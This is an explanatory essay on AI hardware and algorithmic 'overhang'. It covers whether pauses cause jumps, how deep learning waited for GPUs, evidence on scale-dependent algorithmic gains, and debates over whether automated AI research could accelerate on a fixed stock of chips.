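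AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* separates two assumptions behind the argument that a pause in AI development would lead to a jump: that the restriction ends suddenly or laboratories evade it, and that laboratories can then return to where they would have been without it. If progress resumes at its old rate, a five-year pause delays everything by five years. Laboratories would probably recover only part of the lost progress, because they learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and a pause would also interrupt the revenue, investment and research tools that AI provides.

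In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for a historical precedent and found no good one. He examined several hundred graphs from AI Impacts' 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries on cost and production. He was looking for a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the trend, driven by inputs that had improved during the pause.

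The closest match Heninger found was the land speed record. It stalled in 1939, when war diverted industry to other work, and significant progress did not resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers could get them, the record rose very quickly for two years. It still fell short of the old trend and then stalled again. Few people spent much money on the record, and Heninger suspects someone would have built a jet car earlier if speed on land had mattered more.

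Optical cables fit the expected curve better, with a pause followed by a full recovery, but the pause happened because one new generation of cable needed three changes to work together, where most had needed only one. Heninger set this case aside because he was looking for pauses caused by policy or war, though it is a mild example of the original worry, in which engineers are missing an idea while their hardware improves. His search is therefore good evidence about bans but provides little evidence about that worry.

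He suggests several reasons why bans rarely lead to a rebound. Governments add rules more easily than they remove them. When biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, for instance, strict guidelines replaced it. Investors and talented people also leave a field that looks blocked, and the suppliers of its inputs lose a customer. This last reason may not apply to AI. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts blog argues that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

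That comment is weakest on chip demand. In *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a critic of the idea that demand would collapse points out that graphics chips had buyers before AI, and that people would keep running existing models. The first point is weaker now that games no longer dominate the market, but a ban on training alone would leave the demand from existing models in place. Heninger still considers an overhang after a pause plausible, but not the default.

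Some people have turned the overhang argument into a reason to hurry. If the best AI always uses a large share of the world's computers, no stock of idle hardware can build up. According to *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman used this argument in 2023 and then undermined it by rushing to build far more computing hardware. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because new hardware that goes straight into training is not idle. But the page also points out that when training ends, the same machines can run copies of the trained AI.

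A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 10,000 graphics chips to train and about eight to run. If so, the training cluster could run about 1,250 copies. By the earlier formula, being able to run that many copies causes a jump only if the new model is far better than the one it replaces, because copies of the old model could have used the same chips.

The website's stronger objection is that the most capable AI might itself discover a late efficiency gain. A modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a human body uses about as much as a large light bulb, so there may be plenty of room for greater efficiency. An AI that needed much of the world's hardware could find an algorithm that let a thousand copies of it run on the same hardware. Keeping every chip busy would not prevent that. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from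 pausing AI research* also treats unused software efficiency as the largest reserve and the one that a fast-improving AI would use up first, though the model is based on assumptions rather than measurements.

### What a cap on computing power might store up

A cap on the size of training runs would leave researchers free to look for better algorithms. Laboratories would use most of these in runs below the limit, so AI would keep improving during the cap. Only the algorithms that help just in larger runs would add to the jump when the cap ended. Suppose that, during a five-year cap, chips improve 32-fold and better algorithms make each unit of computing 32 times as productive. If the unused algorithms accounted for a factor of four, the jump would be 32 × 4, or 128-fold, rather than 32 × 32, or 1,024-fold.

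Like Shor's algorithm, that stock of ideas would be known but not yet usable, though because of the law rather than a shortage of machines. *Cruxes for overhang* gives reasons to doubt that the stock would grow especially fast. A laboratory barred from training larger models cannot easily turn the spare money and staff into better algorithms, and researchers discover some improvements only by working at a larger scale. But companies that can no longer compete on model size would have a stronger reason to compete on ideas.

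How the cap ends may matter more than how many unused ideas build up under it. Engineers have to build more qubits, so users of Shor's algorithm cannot get a thousand times more hardware overnight, but a legislature can lift a cap in a day. *Cruxes for overhang* suggests raising the cap gradually, so that the unused ideas would come into use a few at a time.

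## Have ideas in AI waited for hardware, and did they arrive suddenly?

Researchers had the main parts of deep learning by 1989, but few of their colleagues took it seriously until graphics processors made large neural networks practical around 2012. Deep learning then transformed the field within a few years, although its best-known record-breaking result was only three to six years ahead of the trend. Studies of language models suggest that the largest gains from new methods still depend on more computing power, which matters for forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development.

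### From backpropagation to graphics processors

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, joined by connections with adjustable weights. The standard way to train one is backpropagation, which works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. The weights are then adjusted to reduce the error. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so it can recognise a shape wherever the shape appears.

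Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, traces backpropagation to 1963 and notes that other researchers reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Deep convolutional networks date from 1982, and a group led by Yann LeCun trained them with backpropagation in 1989. Hooker attributes the long delay that followed largely to unsuitable hardware. Ordinary processors handle complicated instructions well, but they run them mostly one after another and fetch data through a single memory channel. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, which involves many simple operations that could run at the same time. When networks had several layers, their data overwhelmed the memory channel.

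In essays from the early 1980s, researchers argued that deep networks would need massively parallel hardware. Engineers built parallel machines, but designed most of them for logic programming, then the dominant approach to AI. Chips for neural networks had too few buyers to pay for repeated redesigns. In 2020, Hooker estimated that a new chip still cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop.

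The hardware finally came from video games. Graphics processors perform many simple calculations at once to draw a screen, and in the 2000s researchers began using them to train neural networks. According to Hooker, Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Hooker calls this a hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. She thinks the lottery continues because chip designers now optimise for networks that are already commercially successful. Capsule networks, a proposed improvement on convolutional ones, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that most AI researchers use.

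Neural networks waited for hardware much as Shor's algorithm does, but nobody had to build a machine specially for them because graphics chips were already being sold to gamers. The earliest experiments with these chips that Hooker cites date from 2004, so suitable hardware was on sale for about eight years while few researchers used it. By the end of that period, the unused hardware had become a small hardware overhang.

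Large neural networks needed large sets of labelled examples as well as suitable hardware, and ImageNet, the image database behind the 2012 breakthrough, appeared only in 2009. Hooker herself says it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded earlier on different hardware.

### How far AlexNet beat the trend

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, a convolutional network, at the University of Toronto. In 2012 they entered it in the annual ImageNet contest, where programs label photographs and may offer five guesses for each. AlexNet got 16.4 per cent of the images wrong. In the two earlier contests, every entrant had got at least 25 per cent wrong.

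AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump in three ways, because nobody knows which version of the error rate should fall in a straight line. Cutting the error rate from 50 to 49 per cent is surely easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent. The table reconstructs the calculation from each year's winning error rate.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 | Trend for 2012 | AlexNet | Years ahead |
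|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 28.2% | 25.8% | 23.4% | 16.4% | 3 |
| Log (base 2) of 1/error | 1.83 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.61 | 4 |
| 1/error | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 6 |

None of these reaches the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump. But the trend is based on only two contests, so one unusually good or bad year would have changed it completely. Chess gives firmer evidence. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018.

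Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes those in AI look small, because the field moves quickly. A three-year advance in image recognition was enough to make most of the field change its methods. AlexNet was also the first ImageNet entrant to beat the "beginner" level of human performance used in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*.

A different measure could give a much larger jump. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet with 44 times less computation than it took in 2012. They suspect that this understates the progress, because it counts only improvements made after someone had reached AlexNet's level. The methods of 2011 might have needed an astronomical amount of computation to reach it, if they could have reached it at all. On that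 measure AlexNet resembles Shor's algorithm, which replaces a method needing 2¹¹² operations. But nobody ran the old methods long enough to find out how much they needed, whereas the computation needed to factor RSA-2048 with the sieve can be calculated from a formula.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

If AI methods often help only on large computers, many existing methods may not become useful until hardware improves. Researchers test this by measuring whether a method's compute-equivalent gain changes as the amount of computation grows. A gain of 2 means the new method matches the old one's performance with half the computation.

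*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), written for a newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a study by Josephson's team at the University of Chicago. The team added several well-known improvements to a small version of the language model GPT-2, with 165 million adjustable weights, and measured how well it predicted text. Three improvements that help at any size together gave about a 3.5-fold gain. Using earlier publications, the team estimated a 10- to 50-fold gain on large computers from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Josephson estimates that methods like the transformer, whose gains depend on size, account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total historical gain.

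The experiment covers only half of that comparison. The team tested one small model and sorted the methods into two groups partly by whether they appeared only in large models. That is weak evidence, since a lab might leave a method out of its small models for other reasons.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the effect of size directly. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights, as well as LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. At the smallest scale, all the improvements they tested gave a combined 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for better data and other changes they could not test brings the total to about 76-fold.

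An earlier estimate of the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the difference by the way the two kinds of network improve with computation. Suppose an LSTM's avoidable error falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ, where C is the amount of computation, and a transformer's falls in proportion to C⁻ᵇ, with b larger than a. Setting the two errors equal shows that the transformer's gain grows in proportion to

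C^(1 − a/b)

so it has no single value. Their fitted curves put this exponent at roughly a third, which means that a thousand times more computation makes the transformer's advantage about ten times larger. At the scale of a leading model in 2023, they reconstruct the total as follows.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 |
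| Changes that help about equally at every size | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two sources depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compare gains by their logarithms because gains multiply, and by that measure these two sources account for 88 per cent of the total.

Some of what forecasters count as steady algorithmic progress from new ideas may come from running one old idea on larger computers. A laboratory that kept the same transformer design but quadrupled its computation each year would appear to gain about 63 per cent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer.

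Shor's algorithm has the same property in an extreme form, since its advantage over the sieve grows with the length of the key. But the transformer was already better than the LSTM at the smallest sizes tested. It became more valuable as computers grew, but people could benefit from it without waiting for a large one.

### How far to trust these numbers

The figure of 352 is an extrapolation. The fitted curves begin at 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, and the 2023 figure is for more than a million times as many. Gundlach and colleagues checked that the two scale-dependent ideas still account for most of the total if the gap between the exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller. They admit that the LSTMs might have improved faster with more careful tuning at each size. Researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers, and few have made a similar effort for LSTMs.

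Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the study that produced the estimate of 22,000. Their statistical model allowed the scaling exponents to improve over time, but the fitted rates of improvement were tiny, and they judged this kind of progress negligible. They used hundreds of real models, but later models were also larger, so it is hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of size. Gundlach and colleagues separated the two by experiment, though only on models that were very small by current standards. The experiment is better evidence that this kind of progress exists, but how large it is at the frontier remains uncertain.

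Better training data may also account for a large part of the progress, but neither Josephson's team nor Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments on it. They also did not examine reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which have driven much of the progress since 2024.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the fullest follow-up of 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept the finding but question its cause. They describe two simple models in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation available for training. The usual model sets capability equal to A × T. An extreme scale-dependent model sets it equal to T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, so once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the hardware catches up.

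| | Usual model | Scale-dependent model |
|---|---|---|
| A = 100, T = 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithms improve: A = 1,000, T = 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Hardware improves too: A = 1,000, T = 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Both models end at the same level of capability. In the second, the new algorithms add nothing at first, and then a tenfold increase in hardware raises capability a hundredfold. Unused ideas make capability rise more steeply when hardware growth resumes.

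Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the evidence. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have larger computers every year. If the supply of computing power stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of what they had, as university groups already do. If this explanation is right, the record is better evidence of what researchers were looking for than of what exists to be found.

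### AI that does AI research

The dispute matters most for the idea that AI could improve itself without more hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes hypothetical AI systems that can do every task in AI research. Soon after the first such system existed, a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. These systems would find better software, which would make the next generation better and cheaper to run.

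Better AI speeds up research, but each further improvement is harder to find. Assuming that AI software's efficiency doubles about every six months, Forethought concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. If returns to research effort stayed the same, ordinary improvements would be enough to keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, without a sudden breakthrough.

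Josephson's results suggest an obstacle for automated researchers. If the most valuable ideas prove useful only on larger computers, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would find many small improvements and few large ones. The best ideas would have to wait for hardware, as Shor's did. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer laboratories can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that an experiment on hundreds of top chips is small only by the standards of a leading laboratory, and is large enough to reveal many effects that a university would miss.

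Davidson has the stronger argument on one point. A laboratory that stopped buying chips in 2026 would still have an enormous number of them. In Gundlach and colleagues' own reconstruction, moving from the algorithms of 2012 to those of 2023 improved efficiency 3,360-fold at the fixed scale of a 2023 training run, doubling it every 11 months. The transformer would still have been useful if compute had been frozen at that scale. The freeze would have hidden only ideas that need larger runs, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

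Forethought discusses two further obstacles: a fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments, and each new system takes months to train. It answers that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for both experiments and training, so the whole cycle could keep getting shorter. This answer holds only if the improvements work at the scale of the experiments, which is the point in dispute.

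Cunningham and colleagues turn the disagreement into a number that one could measure. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- how much algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort, which they put at about 1;
- how much research effort rises with each additional point of AI capability, which is the unknown;
- how many points of capability better algorithms bring, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

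They measure capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. Each extra point on the index has to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. To estimate the actual increase, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers estimated that a recent model made them four times as productive, which is 9 per cent per point when compounded over 16 points. Reaching the 15 per cent threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain.

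The true figure for that period was probably lower still, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be 2 to 4 per cent per point. But these are averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. In a comparison by Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models.

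A METR experiment of July 2026 gives evidence on the other side. AI agents and people both tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People achieved each further 1 per cent improvement at an estimated labour cost of $2,500. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars, apparently having exhausted the easy ideas.

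AI might also speed up only one part of the work. If two necessary processes each take half the computation and AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for one, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, which could look like the start of an explosion before slowing down. On present evidence, AI research is getting faster, but its advances don't yet speed up further research enough for it to accelerate without more chips.

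### One test and an index of many

How sudden AI's progress looks depends on the measure, as it did for factoring. The sharpest rise of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI scored 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent using the standard software that connects a model to the puzzles, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

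Epoch's index barely departed from its trend. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Epoch's estimates of the trend since 2024 are 14 and 15 points a year, so the new model arrived at most about seven weeks ahead of the trend.

The two results are compatible. A test score usually follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises, staying near zero while every problem is too hard, then climbing quickly and flattening near the top. Converting scores to odds partly corrects for this. A score of 0.5 per cent is odds of 1 to 199, and 62.7 per cent is about 1.7 to 1. Between those two results, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on 24 July, or about 1 to 2.3, as the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The odds roughly tripled each month before that result and grew slightly less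 than threefold each month after it. Three scores cannot establish a trend, but these look more like steady growth than a sudden leap.

The test's designers also chose puzzles that current AI could not solve, so the score was bound to start low. Because the test had no earlier history of scores, AI Impacts' method could not measure how many years early the rise came.

An index, by contrast, averages out a jump in any single ability and misses abilities that no test measures. It might hardly move even if a model gained a skill that mattered as much as breaking RSA-2048. An index can still show a change in the pace of progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before.

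On the same day, the ARC Prize Foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra with connecting software that includes OpenAI's features for managing what the model remembers, and it scored 99.9 per cent. This is a small example of better software taking effect at once because the expensive part, the model, already existed.

### Where AI differs from factoring

Because of Shor's proof, people knew in advance what a large quantum computer could do, and engineers can calculate what machine the algorithm needs. No such proof exists for AI methods. The best substitute is to fit a curve to the results of small models and extend it to larger ones, which can go wrong. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional computation on larger models rather than more data. Two years later a group at DeepMind showed that model size and data should grow together, and later work traced the mistake partly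 to the small models behind the original advice.

The lack of proof makes surprises more likely in AI. Shor's algorithm is known to need a machine that doesn't exist yet, but an AI method that needs scale may look like a failed experiment. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods could even make small models worse and large ones better. Nobody knows which methods of this kind laboratories have already tried and abandoned.

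Small neural networks are useful, which makes sudden jumps in AI less likely. In the 1990s, cash machines read cheques with LeNet, a convolutional network that LeCun's group developed at Bell Labs. It had about 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many as AlexNet. Each size of network since then has found some use and helped fund the next. A quantum computer with half the logical qubits needed for RSA-2048, by contrast, can't break any key that anyone should still be using. AI's effects are therefore likely to spread over more steps than those of quantum factoring, except for abilities that have a threshold, which may include doing AI research without human help.

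The supply of hardware makes a sudden change more likely in AI. Factories already mass-produce AI chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow 8,600-fold in under eight years. Breaking RSA-2048 currently requires about 8,600 times as many physical qubits as Google's Willow chip has. So an AI idea that needs much more hardware may wait years, rather than the decades Shor's algorithm has waited, and one that needs no more hardware would not have to wait. If current AI lacks only one ingredient for general intelligence, the first system to have it could also have the speed and wide knowledge of existing models, and its owner could run many copies immediately.

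This pressure has limits, because chips need buildings, electricity and permission. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Better AI can also help design better AI, whereas a machine that factors numbers doesn't speed up the construction of the next one. Current estimates suggest this feedback is too weak to sustain itself. If it became strong enough, AI progress could accelerate, and there is no similar reason to expect that of quantum factoring.

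The encryption that Shor's algorithm threatens has a known replacement, which limits the harm even if a quantum computer appears suddenly. Nobody has a comparable remedy for AI, which would affect jobs, courts, armies and laboratories in many different ways. Cunningham and colleagues expect faster change to raise adjustment costs, and they warn that it would leave less time to put safeguards in place. A jump of the same size would therefore probably do more damage in AI than in cryptography, even with as much warning.
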